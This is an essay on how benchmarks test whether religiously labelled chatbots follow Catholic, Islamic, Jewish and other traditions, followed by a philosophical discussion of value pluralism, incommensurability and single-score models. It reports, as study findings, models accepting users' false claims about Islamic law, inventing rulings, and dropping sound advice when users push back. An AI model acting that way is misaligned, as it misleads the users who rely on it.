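People who choose a chatbot for its Catholic or Islamic label expect its answers to differ from an ordinary chatbot's. Several groups have built tests that can show whether the answers differ. It is harder to find out whether the tradition is any part of the reason for a model's answers.

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. The difference matters for prediction because a model that gets familiar cases right for the wrong reasons may get unfamiliar ones wrong. Most existing tests measure performance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object in *Beyond Verdicts* that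 these tests mainly check whether a model matches people's judgments.

A model has probably been trained on the standard moral dilemmas and the published commentary on them, so a good answer may imitate that commentary. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and they recommend writing cases that are not in any model's training data. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, according to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, a philosopher.

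Moral cases also mix relevant features with irrelevant ones. Deceiving your wife is usually wrong, but not if you are planning her surprise party. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant feature changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. Which features are relevant depends partly on the tradition. UAB Reporter gives the day of the week as an example of an irrelevant feature, since a lie is no better on a Monday than on a Tuesday. But the day matters a great deal if an Orthodox Jew asks whether to accept an extra shift on a Saturday.

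This is a good reason to accept another of their proposals, an international effort to develop culturally specific tests of moral competence. The same reason counts against the proposal in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) to measure competence by structural conditions before anyone decides which values a model should have. A tester can check some kinds of consistency that way, but can't tell whether a model is right to treat Saturday differently from other days without knowing whose rules it is supposed to apply.

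### Knowledge of the tradition

A model that doesn't know what a tradition teaches can follow it only by luck. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on Islamic law. Its 718 test items come from 38 legal texts written over 1,200 years and cover four Sunni and three Shia schools. The easiest items test recall of books and facts. Moderate tasks include listing the conditions for a valid contract. The hardest include finding the reason behind a ruling and extending it by analogy to a new case.

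The best model was right 67.65% of the time and hallucinated 21.25% of the time, making up something such as a ruling or a scholar's opinion. Several models were right less than 35% of the time and hallucinated more than 55% of the time. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved only two of the nine models by more than 1%.

The models did worse on the moderate items than on the hardest ones, with hallucination rates of up to 73% on some moderate tasks. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that this is because moderate tasks, such as listing the conditions of a contract, need answers that match the text, while the hardest tasks, such as discussing why a rule exists, leave room for general knowledge and fluent prose. If they are right, the result is an example of the facsimile problem. But a language model did much of the marking, and it may have been more lenient with long discussions.

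Some of the questions contained a false claim about Islamic law. Six of the nine models accepted such claims more than 40% of the time, and the worst accepted 86.27% of them. If a user had asked why every school permits something that they all forbid, the models would often have explained why it was permitted without correcting the user.

Few ordinary Muslims could list a medieval school's conditions for a valid contract, and that doesn't make them less Muslim. A low score therefore counts more against using a model as a source of rulings than against describing its outlook as Islamic. But an ordinary Muslim usually knows when to ask a scholar, whereas some of the models were wrong more than half the time and declined to answer less than 1% of the time. Elmahjub and colleagues summarise an earlier test, on four Sunni schools' rules on worship, in which Google's Gemini instead declined 90%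 of the questions and got 1% wrong. GPT-4o answered more of them and more often gave confident wrong answers. It also got 56% right on the Hanafi school but only 37% on the Maliki school, so a single label like "Islamic" can hide large differences in a model's accuracy from school to school.

These tests measure what a model can recall without looking anything up. Ansari and Magisterium AI, which draw on libraries of religious texts, should do better on material such as lists of conditions. But retrieval won't eliminate errors, judging by similar commercial research tools for lawyers. Elmahjub and colleagues cite a study in which one such tool was accurate 65% of the time and hallucinated 17% of the time. Newer models may also recall more Islamic law than the nine they tested.

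The IslamTrust test comes closer to measuring a model's values by checking whether its multiple-choice answers agree with ethical principles that Sunni Muslims broadly share. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) reports that the best model's answers agreed 66.5% of the time. But multiple-choice answers may predict little about how a model responds in other settings. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Even a perfect score would show only that a model knows what the principles require, just as Raz's Catholic expert on rabbinical law knows what its rules require without accepting them.

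### Advice on everyday problems

People seeking advice seldom ask quiz questions about doctrine, so Kadous and Olsen wrote 140 practical problems in which the user doesn't ask what Islam teaches. They based the problems on the jurist al-Nawawi's collection of Quranic verses and hadith about conduct. For example, they turned the chapter on backbiting into a request for help with a message telling the team what a credit-stealing coworker is really like.

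After the model's first answer, the user pushes back once by asking it to leave religion out, insisting that everyone thinks the plan is fine, misquoting a ruling, offering a good cause as an excuse, flattering the model, or saying that the model would help if it cared. Two other language models then score the advice from −1, for supporting something wrong, to +1, for the kind of advice the Prophet might have given.

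When users hadn't mentioned their religion, Ansari scored +0.48 after the pushback, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the general model it runs on, scored −0.26. Ansari's library and instructions therefore made a large difference. But when Kadous and Olsen gave both systems a one-page guide to being a good companion, Gemini scored +0.70 and Ansari +0.66. Anyone could therefore get most of what Ansari added by pasting a page of text into a general chatbot.

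The library sometimes seems to have made the advice worse. One user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other had spoken fondly of him. Ansari found a teaching that permits a kind lie to make peace between people, praised the plan and wrote the messages. The judges gave this the lowest score. Kadous and Olsen agree that the concession is genuine but think Ansari misapplied it. I am not sure every jurist would call this a misapplication, because reconciling brothers sounds like exactly what the concession is for. Scholars had not yet formally reviewed the test when the paper appeared.

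Kadous, Olsen and others later extended the method to eight traditions in *FaithfulBench*, including a secular one for comparison. They gave five models 555 problems in three ways: without mentioning the user's faith, with one line stating it (for example, that the user was a practising Catholic), and with a one-page guide to giving advice in that tradition. The table gives each model's average score across the eight traditions after the user pushed back.

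| Model | Faith not mentioned | Faith stated | Guide supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

All five models improved when they received the one line, so they could give advice closer to the tradition than they did by default. The further gain from the guide is harder to interpret because the judges read it too, so it also gave the models more information about what the judges were looking for.

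When the models had no information about the user's faith, they did best on Buddhism, Taoism and the secular tradition, averaging +0.45, and worst on Catholicism and Sunni Islam, averaging −0.03. The researchers read a sample of the low-scoring answers and found that the models often treated binding rules as options and guilt as something to relieve. In one case, a new employee's weekly meeting clashed with Friday prayers. Inkling correctly described praying with the congregation as an obligation, then wrote that only he could decide whether missing it was acceptable. The researchers call this pattern a "secular therapeutic default". They acknowledge that they didn't code the transcripts systematically, but the pattern would explain why the models did worst on the traditions with the most binding rules.

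A general chatbot can't identify a user as Catholic if they never mention religion, and treating all such users as Catholic would serve most of them badly, so I wouldn't count a low score in the first column against it. I would count it against a chatbot sold as Catholic, because its users have in effect stated their faith by choosing it.

### Mentioning religion

Other tests penalise a model for failing to bring religion up. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, scored 20 models on 807 questions about how to live well, first by general criteria and then by Christian ones. The average was 78 out of 100 by the general criteria and 61 by the Christian ones. On questions about faith it fell from 79 to 48, but on questions about health only from 80 to 75. In one example, a user is struggling to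 forgive a friend. Advice to forgive for the sake of one's own healing gets a low Christian score, while advice that also cites Ephesians and recommends prayer gets a high one.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models are not neutral between worldviews, which is plausible, but the fall in the scores doesn't establish it. The criteria changed while the questions stayed the same, and criteria that require Christian reasons will lower the score of any answer written for a general audience. To find out whether the models are especially far from Christianity, someone would need to score the same answers by other criteria too, such as Muslim and Confucian ones. The Christian criteria come from Gloo, a Christian technology company, which based them on beliefs it considers common to the major Christian traditions.

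Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) set a much lower standard in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They put 150 everyday questions about subjects such as honesty, marriage and loss to 27 models, and gave full marks for any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader. Only about 8% of the answers contained one. They also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion. The researchers come from a group of American universities, most of them religious.

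The gap between those expectations and the models' answers is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They began with 343 and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. Across all 343, the average person's expectation was about "maybe". One of the 150 is "How old is the universe?", for which 13.8 billion years seems a complete answer. The marking may also have been too strict. The paper gives a GPT-5.4 answer as an example of one with no religious content, although the answer suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor".

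Citing scripture is weak evidence that a chatbot is following a religious tradition, because general models can easily be prompted to do it. When Kadous and Olsen told such models that the user was a practising Muslim, the share of first answers citing the Quran or hadith rose from almost none to between 64% and 98%, even for problems with no obvious connection to Islam. It is still worth checking whether a chatbot labelled as religious leaves religion out, because a Christian chatbot that never mentioned prayer would disappoint its users.

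### Who decides what is faithful

Each of these tests needs someone to say what the tradition's answer is. *FaithfulBench* scores advice to Jews mainly by *Mesillat Yesharim*, a 1738 book on moral character, and advice to Buddhists by the *Dhammapada*. Both have standing in their traditions, but a Jew who looks first to Jewish law might have chosen another book. Language models drafted the test material under the researchers' direction. Reviewers competent in the tradition audited only the Sunni, Jewish and Catholic parts, examining each part's guide and a sample of ten problems. Kadous, the paper's lead author, reviewed the Sunni part.

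The Protestant part shows how much the results depend on the standard. The researchers first wrote 100 problems for six families of denominations and a single guide for all six. With that guide, the models averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran problems and +0.32 on the Methodist ones. The researchers realised they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled, and dropped the material.

A language model then answered 50 ordinary pastoral questions seven times, each time using only the texts that a different Protestant tradition accepts as authoritative. The concrete advice was the same on 78% of the questions, differed only in emphasis on 6%, and conflicted on 16%. The conflicts were mainly about the use of force, oaths, rules about the body and the calendar, and rules about money and the household. The final test includes only questions on which the traditions agree. A model could therefore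 get a perfect Protestant score while giving Lutherans Baptist advice on every question that divides the two traditions, which are the questions that matter for calling a model Lutheran or Baptist.

*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) tests language models on disagreements among Christians as well as on shared beliefs. It divides doctrine into core beliefs (such as the Trinity), serious disagreements between churches (such as infant baptism), and matters on which Christians can safely differ (such as musical instruments in worship). A model loses marks for giving a Catholic a Baptist answer or for blurring several views into a vague consensus. In tests of 14 models, instructions to compare perspectives helped with disagreements between churches but could do harm on core beliefs and in emergencies.

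Chao, who works for a group called Fide AI, acknowledges that the design is Protestant. It treats ordination as a secondary matter, a view Catholics reject. He adjusts for this by penalising a model that tells a Catholic user that defined dogma is private opinion, which protects the Catholic answer but leaves the categories Protestant.

He also scores whether the models recognise when someone needs a pastor, a doctor, a lawyer or the emergency services, which a test of doctrine alone would miss. In one example, a woman feels unsafe at home and her husband cites the church's teaching on submission. She needs help with her safety more than an accurate account of the doctrine. Giving the models structured instructions raised their overall scores by about 4 points on average, but their scores on this measure rose by 10.8.

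### Whether the tradition controls the answer

A model can describe a tradition accurately and give faithful advice when prompted, yet act differently when it has to make the decision. VirtueBench, a test that Tim Hwang built at the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, gives the model the role of the person deciding. The virtuous option has a downside, and the other option comes with an excuse. According to *FaithfulBench*, models that could identify the virtuous option in the abstract chose it far less often when faced with this temptation, and did worst on courage.

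Like the merchants who underpaid *zakat*, a model could fall short of a standard it accepts. A tester could look for signs of this by later showing the model its own choice, without saying whose it was, and asking whether it was right. If the model judges the choice wrong, it is at least applying the same standard to itself as to others. If it approves of whatever it chose, the standard it recited in the abstract had little influence on it.

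*FaithfulBench* adds that scripture changed the model's play in Hwang's Ultimatum Game experiment when the model could deliberate. This suggests that a religious text can influence more than what a model says about religion. To attribute the influence to Christianity, one would compare the passage with others of similar length and tone, including some from another religion. If a passage from the *Analects* had the same effect, the model might just be responding to solemn advice.

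A model's explanations are another possible source of evidence. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score how well a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them and combines them into a judgment. Chao describes MoReBench, a test that also scores the reasoning process, using criteria developed with moral philosophers. Both approaches reveal more than the verdict alone, but neither shows whether the explanation affected the verdict.

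A tester can check whether a model's advice depends on the explanation it gives by changing the fact that the explanation relies on. Suppose a chatbot advises a Jewish shop assistant to turn down a shift because it falls on the Sabbath. The advice should change if the shift moves from Saturday to Tuesday, but not if the shop sells shoes instead of books. If the chatbot still advises against the Tuesday shift and gives a new explanation, its original advice didn't depend on the Sabbath.

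*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) focuses on testing whether a model picks out the same moral features when a case changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the change from books to shoes. This avoids a circularity in many other tests, which use one language model to judge another's moral competence before anyone has shown that the judge is competent. Stability isn't enough, though, because a model that ignored the Sabbath every time would also be stable.

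Many models' moral judgments are not even stable. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgments. They conclude that earlier findings about those judgments don't hold up. The language of the question can also affect accuracy. In the test of Sunni rules on worship, GPT-4o was right 46% of the time in English but only 28% in Arabic. This is an odd weakness for a model of Islamic law, because the main sources are in Arabic. *FaithfulBench* and Chao's test are both in English only, so neither could reveal such a gap.

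A model's outlook should also last through a long conversation. A draft companion study to *FaithfulBench* found that a guide in the prompt loses some of its effect when other text separates it from the user's problem, most of all for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. The researchers also fine-tuned a model to give the kind of advice the guide produces, but without the guide. It did better than the prompted model at every distance they tested, up to 12,000 tokens, and its scores fell about half as fast. This is some evidence that an outlook lasts longer when it comes from fine-tuning than from a prompt. But they trained the model on all the traditions at once, so the lasting effect was a readiness to advise each user by that user's own faith.

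### Whether steerability counts against a label

Steerability is how readily a model takes on a moral outlook when asked. Builders of religious chatbots depend on it, because without it a Catholic prompt would have no effect. But it also makes their products hard to interpret. With the right guide, Claude Sonnet 5 gives advice that scores close to the maximum on average across eight traditions that contradict one another. The model can't hold all eight as its own view, and the scores give no reason to single out one.

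Someone who can speak from several points of view may still have one of their own. A hospital chaplain may be a devout Methodist and still help a Muslim patient think about his illness in Muslim terms, but she would probably refuse to do some things for any patient. To find out whether a model has anything comparable, one should look at what stays the same in its answers across all its prompts. If the researchers are right about the therapeutic default, that outlook is a better candidate for a general model's own ethics than any religion it adopts on request, although a page of instructions overrides even that default.

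Whether a labelled product should keep to its tradition when a user asks it not to depends on what its maker has promised. In one *FaithfulBench* problem, a Catholic woman has to make medical decisions for her dying father in a place where assisted dying is legal. When she said she was Catholic, GPT-5.6 Terra explained that the Church can't approve of intentionally causing death, and recommended palliative care and a priest. When she then asked it to set her faith aside and say what was sensible, it answered in terms of secular medical ethics and gave great weight to her father's own choice, and its score fell from +1 to −1.

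This counts in the score as a betrayal of her faith, although she had asked a different question. Raz's Catholic expert could explain rabbinical law to his friend and then, if asked, explain what the civil courts require. A reference tool can do the same if it makes clear which point of view it is answering from. Users can expect more of a product that is offered to Catholics as a companion in hard decisions, and they could reasonably complain if one sentence was enough to make it drop the Church's teaching.

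This kind of reversal is fairly common. When the models had been told the user's faith and began with a correct answer, they retracted at least part of it in 17% of conversations. Kadous and Olsen reduced the problem in Ansari with a single instruction not to retract sound advice because the user was insistent or hurt. Ansari's score rose from +0.48 to +0.84, and they plan to add the instruction to the actual product.

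However, none of the six kinds of pushback gives the model a good reason to change its mind. A model could therefore get a perfect score even if it would keep telling a user to pay *zakat* after learning that her savings were below the threshold. In some versions of the pushback that cites an authority, the user says that his own sheikh has permitted the act. The test counts this as a mistake about the law, but real users sometimes have such a ruling from a qualified scholar, and many Muslims would think it right to follow him over a chatbot.

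### A test plan

Someone checking a religious label could combine the best parts of these studies. They should test the finished product, with its instructions and library, because that is what the label describes. Ansari, for example, scored very differently from its underlying model.

| Test | What to do | What would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen cases | Have scholars write new cases and keep them private | Much worse answers than on published cases |
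| Paraphrases | Reword the question, reorder the options and ask several times | The advice changes when nothing relevant has |
| Relevant changes | Alter one fact that matters to the tradition | The advice stays the same |
| Languages | Ask in the languages of the sources and of the users | The advice depends on the language |
| A rival tradition | Add a passage from another tradition without asking the model to adopt it | The advice moves towards the rival |
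| User pressure | Push back with bad reasons and with good ones | The model gives way to both, or to neither |
| Disputed questions | Ask about matters on which the schools differ | One school's answer appears as the whole tradition's |

The unseen cases need to stay private because published cases soon become training data. Elmahjub and colleagues released only 20% of their test items for this reason.

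Repeating each question matters too, because a chatbot's answers can vary. Kadous and Olsen collected one response for each version of a problem, and so did *FaithfulBench*. Suppose a chatbot answers a question strictly 80% of the time and leniently the rest. A single trial would usually make it look strict, but ten trials would include at least one lenient answer about 89% of the time. Two parishioners who asked it the same question could easily get different advice.

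Scholars from more than one school of the tradition should judge the answers separately, without knowing which ones came from the model. Some answers should come from other scholars, to show how much disagreement is normal. If two scholars agree on 85% of the cases, it would be unreasonable to expect the model to agree with either on 95%. On disputed questions, scholars who hold the minority view should judge how the model presents that view.

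The judges should also see answers from an ordinary chatbot given a one-line prompt naming the tradition, and answers from the product after the tester has replaced its instructions with a rival tradition's. If the judges can't tell the product from the ordinary chatbot, its answers may still be faithful, but the maker has added little. If they can't tell the product from the version with the rival's instructions, the label is wrong, because nothing in the advice comes from this tradition in particular.

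The other failures are not equally serious. A chatbot that gets contract law wrong may need a better library. One that is less accurate in Arabic may still deserve its label in English, though its maker should disclose the weakness. One that presents a single school's answer as the whole tradition's needs a narrower label, such as "Hanafi" instead of "Islamic". Ignoring facts that the tradition treats as decisive, or changing the advice whenever a user insists, is much more damaging, because a better library wouldn't fix either fault and a narrower label would still be inaccurate.

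## What pluralism about values does and does not support

A chatbot could pass every test of fidelity to Sunni teaching and still give advice that a Catholic or an atheist thinks is wrong. Its maker might appeal to pluralism and answer that a machine can have one legitimate morality among several. People use "pluralism" for at least four different claims, and each supports a model built on one tradition in a different way.

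### Four claims about moral difference

The table applies each claim to a familiar dispute, whether it is wrong to lend money at interest.

| Claim | Applied to lending at interest |
|---|---|
| Moral disagreement: people disagree deeply about morality | Many Muslims think it is wrong, and many other people don't |
| Value pluralism: there are several basic values | Protecting poor borrowers and honouring free agreements both matter, and neither is a form of the other |
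| Moral relativism: moral truth or justification is relative | "Lending at interest is wrong" may be true by one tradition's standards and false by another's |
| Reasonable pluralism: free people reasoning well will go on disagreeing | Informed, fair-minded people will probably never all agree about it |

Moral disagreement gives builders reason to expect models of different traditions to give different answers, though they still have to check. The disagreement doesn't show that any of the answers is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), it is controversial whether the disagreements between societies matter more than the agreements.

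Value pluralism is associated with Isaiah Berlin, who argued that goods such as liberty and equality can conflict and that no single measure underlies them all. If he was right, this is true for everyone, and one correct morality could still contain all the basic values. The conflicts also arise within a single tradition, as when a judge must choose between justice and mercy. Value pluralism is therefore no reason to prefer an Islamic model to a secular one. It is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to combine values into a single score.

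Relativism seems to offer more support than pluralism does. David Wong defends a version in which there is no single true morality, but only some moralities are acceptable, which he calls a "bounded plurality" (*Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, 2023). On such a view, a chatbot that answered "You owe 2.5%" could be saying something true relative to Islamic law. But this makes fidelity to the tradition more important, because an answer that misstates the tradition's standards isn't true relative to them.

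Relativists also have to decide whose standards count. If the standards of the person judging count, the judgements of a chatbot with no standards of its own are relative to nothing. If the standards of the person being judged count, an Islamic model suits a Muslim user but not her Hindu neighbour. Gilbert Harman, in a stricter version of relativism, argued that telling someone what she ought to do implies that she has motivating reasons to do it, and that such reasons usually come from an implicit agreement among people. On his view, the judgement is valid only if both speaker and listener are parties to the agreement, and a chatbot presumably is not.

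Reasonable pluralism, an idea from John Rawls, does not imply that moral truth varies, so someone who believes in a single moral truth, such as the Pope, could accept it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, presents it as the view that even someone who had discovered the moral truth would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. This is a reason not to force a model of one tradition on people who reject that tradition, but it is not an objection to offering the model to people who want it.

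Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most compare the models' answers with a supposedly correct one. They think reasonable pluralism counts against this method. Their criticism is fair for tests of morality in general, but a test of fidelity to a tradition can still have correct answers, since an atheist and a Muslim jurist can agree that the rate of *zakat* is generally 2.5%.

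### The small-improvement argument

The difficulty that value pluralism raises for scores is easiest to see in an example from Joseph Raz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang named and generalized the argument, which goes like this for the two careers.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
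2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore, the two original careers aren't equally good either, because a small improvement would then have been enough to tip the balance.

Philosophers call such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

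Now suppose a program gives the legal career a score of 7. It must also give the musical career 7, since any other number would make one of them better. The higher salary raises the legal career to 7.1, and 7.1 is more than 7, so the program ranks law above music. Premise 3 denies exactly that. Other numbers don't help, because the same thing happens with any score *u*:

$$u(\text{law}) = u(\text{music}) \ \text{ and } \ u(\text{law}^+) > u(\text{law}) \ \Rightarrow \ u(\text{law}^+) > u(\text{music})$$

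Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A single score can't record that two options are neither.

In a scoring model, a trivial fact can therefore decide a grave choice. Lahoz-Beltra's Christian model gives property a weight of only 0.2, but if two very different groups of people tied on everything else, a slight difference in damage to a fence would decide which group lived. Learned models have the same problem. The kitchen robot's learned reward is a single number, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that such a reward cannot encode goals that allow for incommensurable values.

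The difficulty often begins with the data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that researchers usually ask people which of two alternatives they prefer without letting them answer that the two are incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a tourist who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking it over. The record of his choice is the same in all three cases.

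Some philosophers reject the small-improvement argument. *The small improvement argument* (2008) and Gustafsson (2013) object that it may be indeterminate which career is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Others think that one career is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Chang accepts that neither is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they are related in a further way, which she calls being "on a par". She would say the same about the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

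A builder doesn't need to settle how the careers are related. If they are incommensurable, on a par or indeterminately related, an exact score is more precise than the comparison allows. If an exact answer exists but nobody knows it, the builder doesn't know which score to give.

Value pluralism alone doesn't entail incommensurability, as the Stanford entry notes. Someone may value both music and money and know exactly how much she would pay for a concert. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. That conclusion needs the small-improvement argument, or something like it, as well as Berlin's view.

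Incommensurability also differs from disagreement. Wang imagines ethicists who agree about everything, including that several ways of weighing the values are permissible. Members of a tradition with no internal disputes could still face hard choices.

### Replacing the single score

Wang suggests building many scoring models with slightly different weights and treating one option as better than another only if every model ranks it higher. The idea draws on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each rank the options in a different permissible way.

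Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying scores 8 for family and 2 for justice, and joining scores the reverse. Suppose also that his tradition permits any weight on family from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on justice.

| Option | Total if family counts 0.4 | Total if family counts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
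| Stay with his mother | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Join the Free French | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Join, with slightly more to contribute (justice 8.5) | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Join, with much more to contribute (justice 12) | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Joining wins at one end of the range of permitted weights and staying wins at the other, so the program reports that neither is better. Raz's example requires this result to survive the small improvement, and it does. The large improvement changes the result, because joining then wins at every permitted weight.

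A range suits a tradition better than a single set of weights, since few theologians would defend a weight of 2.5 over 2.4. But someone still has to justify ending the range at 0.6 rather than 0.62. Wang presents the proposal as conceptual, does not test whether it would work in practice, and expects it to take more time and resources than a single score.

Another approach uses no weights. The program ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. This produces a partial ordering, which means some pairs are left unranked, but it leaves too many unranked. In Wang's example, it can't rank preventing the Holocaust above eating a piece of cake, because the cake is tastier. A range of weights also produces a partial ordering, but one that can rank such pairs.

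Whichever method it uses, a program may be left with two options and still have to act. *The Specification Trap* argues that it must then fall back on a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and criticizes all three. Choosing arbitrarily seems harmless in some cases. Amartya Sen holds that a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so a tourist who ranks neither Lisbon nor Barcelona above the other can toss a coin. But a coin toss seems wrong for Sartre's student, and in his case a program has good reason to hand the decision back to him.

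A series of arbitrary choices can also leave someone worse off. A woman might leave law for music, then leave music for a legal job slightly worse than her first, even though neither move takes her to something worse than what she is leaving. John Broome proposes that she stick to her earlier decision unless she is prepared to disown it. A program could follow this advice only if it kept a record of what it had already turned down.

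The tradition may have its own way of settling conflicts between values. Raz imagines someone who is insulted when offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on a spouse's company is part of what it takes to have that kind of relationship. A believer might feel the same about being offered money to give up her Sabbath. A model's builder should therefore ask which goods the tradition allows people to trade before asking at what rate.

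Traditions also have procedures for settling disagreements. In the Talmud, a heavenly voice declares that the rival schools of Hillel and Shammai both speak the words of the living God, but that the law follows Hillel. A program can store that ruling without giving either school a score.

Some choices belong to the individual. The Church regards both marriage and life in a convent as good, so a Catholic woman deciding between them isn't supposed to look up the answer. Chang thinks that when the reasons people are given don't settle a choice, they can create new ones by committing to an option. A model can explain what is good about each life, but it can't make that commitment for her.

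### From a legitimate tradition to a genuine view

Even if every tradition in question is legitimate, it doesn't follow that a model has an ethical view. The tempting argument goes as follows.

1. More than one moral tradition is legitimate.
2. This model gives the verdicts of one of them.
3. Therefore, this model has a legitimate ethical view of its own.

Both premises could be true of a printed catechism, because they concern what the verdicts are, while the conclusion concerns who holds them. The argument also needs the premise that anything that gives a tradition's verdicts shares its view, and none of the four claims about moral difference supports that.

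Whether pluralism is true doesn't affect whether a model trained on a tradition can be called a culturally specific ethical agent. Even if there is only one true morality and the tradition has it badly wrong, its believers still hold ethical views.

Relativism makes a morality depend on whoever has it, but that does not show that a model has one. On Wong's account, moralities exist to regulate cooperation between people and to help individuals keep their motives coherent. A model could help its users with both, but so could a good book. Before calling the morality the model's own, someone would have to show that the model has motives to keep coherent.

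The wording of the research can obscure the difference between following a policy's procedure and accepting the policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) requires that a model asked to follow an organisation's policy "genuinely adopts" it and doesn't just imitate the results. This requirement is reasonable because, in one area of decision-making, models were about equally accurate even though some matched the organisation's process much more closely than others. But a non-Muslim accountant can follow the procedure for calculating *zakat* exactly without accepting any duty to pay it. "Adopting" a policy in this sense means making decisions the way the organisation does. That is worth testing, but it doesn't show that anyone accepts the policy.

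Pluralism can support allowing a community to build a moral model for its own members. If reasonable people will go on disagreeing, a Sunni or Catholic community shouldn't have to convince everyone else of its morality first.

### Designs for people who disagree

Gabriel asks how to choose principles for AI fairly when people don't share a morality, and he considers three approaches. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people accept for different religious or philosophical reasons. Another is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. The last is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by voting and discussion.

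Each approach has problems, as Gabriel acknowledges. Published codes of AI ethics use the same words, such as "fairness," but differ on what those words require, and the largest share of the codes in one survey came from companies. People behind a veil of ignorance would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant and a public service. Theorems in social choice theory show that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies every condition that seems reasonable.

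*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model by what each would do. Suppose a user asks whether her widowed mother should move in with her.

| Kind of pluralism | Answer to the question about the mother | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out every reasonable answer | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable |
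| Steerable | Gives a Confucian answer if asked for one | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Answers "yes" 70% of the time if 70% of a chosen population would | Someone must choose the population, and harmful majority views come out most often |

"Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a public finds acceptable at a given time. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey but is a strange way to advise anybody, since the daughter would get one answer or the other by chance. Religious chatbots mainly need steerable pluralism, although a good one would also be Overton-pluralistic about disputes within its own tradition.

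Sorensen and colleagues suspected that training a model to be helpful and safe makes its answers less varied than people's. They measured the distance between models' answers and people's, where 0 means an identical spread. For one version of Google's Gemma, the distance to Japanese survey answers was 0.33 before this training and 0.51 after it. Most of the other models they tested also moved further from people's answers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes the problem to commercial incentives as well as technique, because companies want products that behave consistently.

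Critics disagree about what these designs lack. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model must do more than cover many opinions. It shouldn't just agree when a user takes a side on a contested question, and if it changes its answer, the user should be able to tell whether an argument or her annoyance changed it. These are sound demands for a religious chatbot, and a tester can check whether the chatbot meets them even if it has no view to defend.

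Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, think the field gives people's actual values too much authority. They want every system to aim at competence while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and they allow pluralism only within those limits. Their honesty rule would apparently have stopped Ansari from writing the false messages to the estranged brothers. But some Muslim teaching permits a kind lie to make peace, so adopting the rule means taking a side in a moral dispute. Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that their limits are culturally loaded, and reply that the limits match what people want from AI on reflection. That may be true of most people but not of every tradition.

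### One model for each tradition, or one for all

A community that has its own model can choose the texts, have its scholars inspect the answers, and refuse changes. It can also make it hard for users to talk the model out of the tradition. But this takes money and expertise, and a model for a small community may be worse at other tasks. A single model that represents many traditions is cheaper for each community, and can help a Jewish-Catholic couple compare what their traditions teach about raising a child. But the company that owns the model decides which traditions are available and how the model answers when a user doesn't name one.

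*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh's point that alignment must also settle who has the authority to choose values, and in what contexts. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a framework that also covers where the values came from, how builders measured and combined them, and whether the result is legitimate. Using one model for everyone makes these questions harder, because no single community can answer them for the others.

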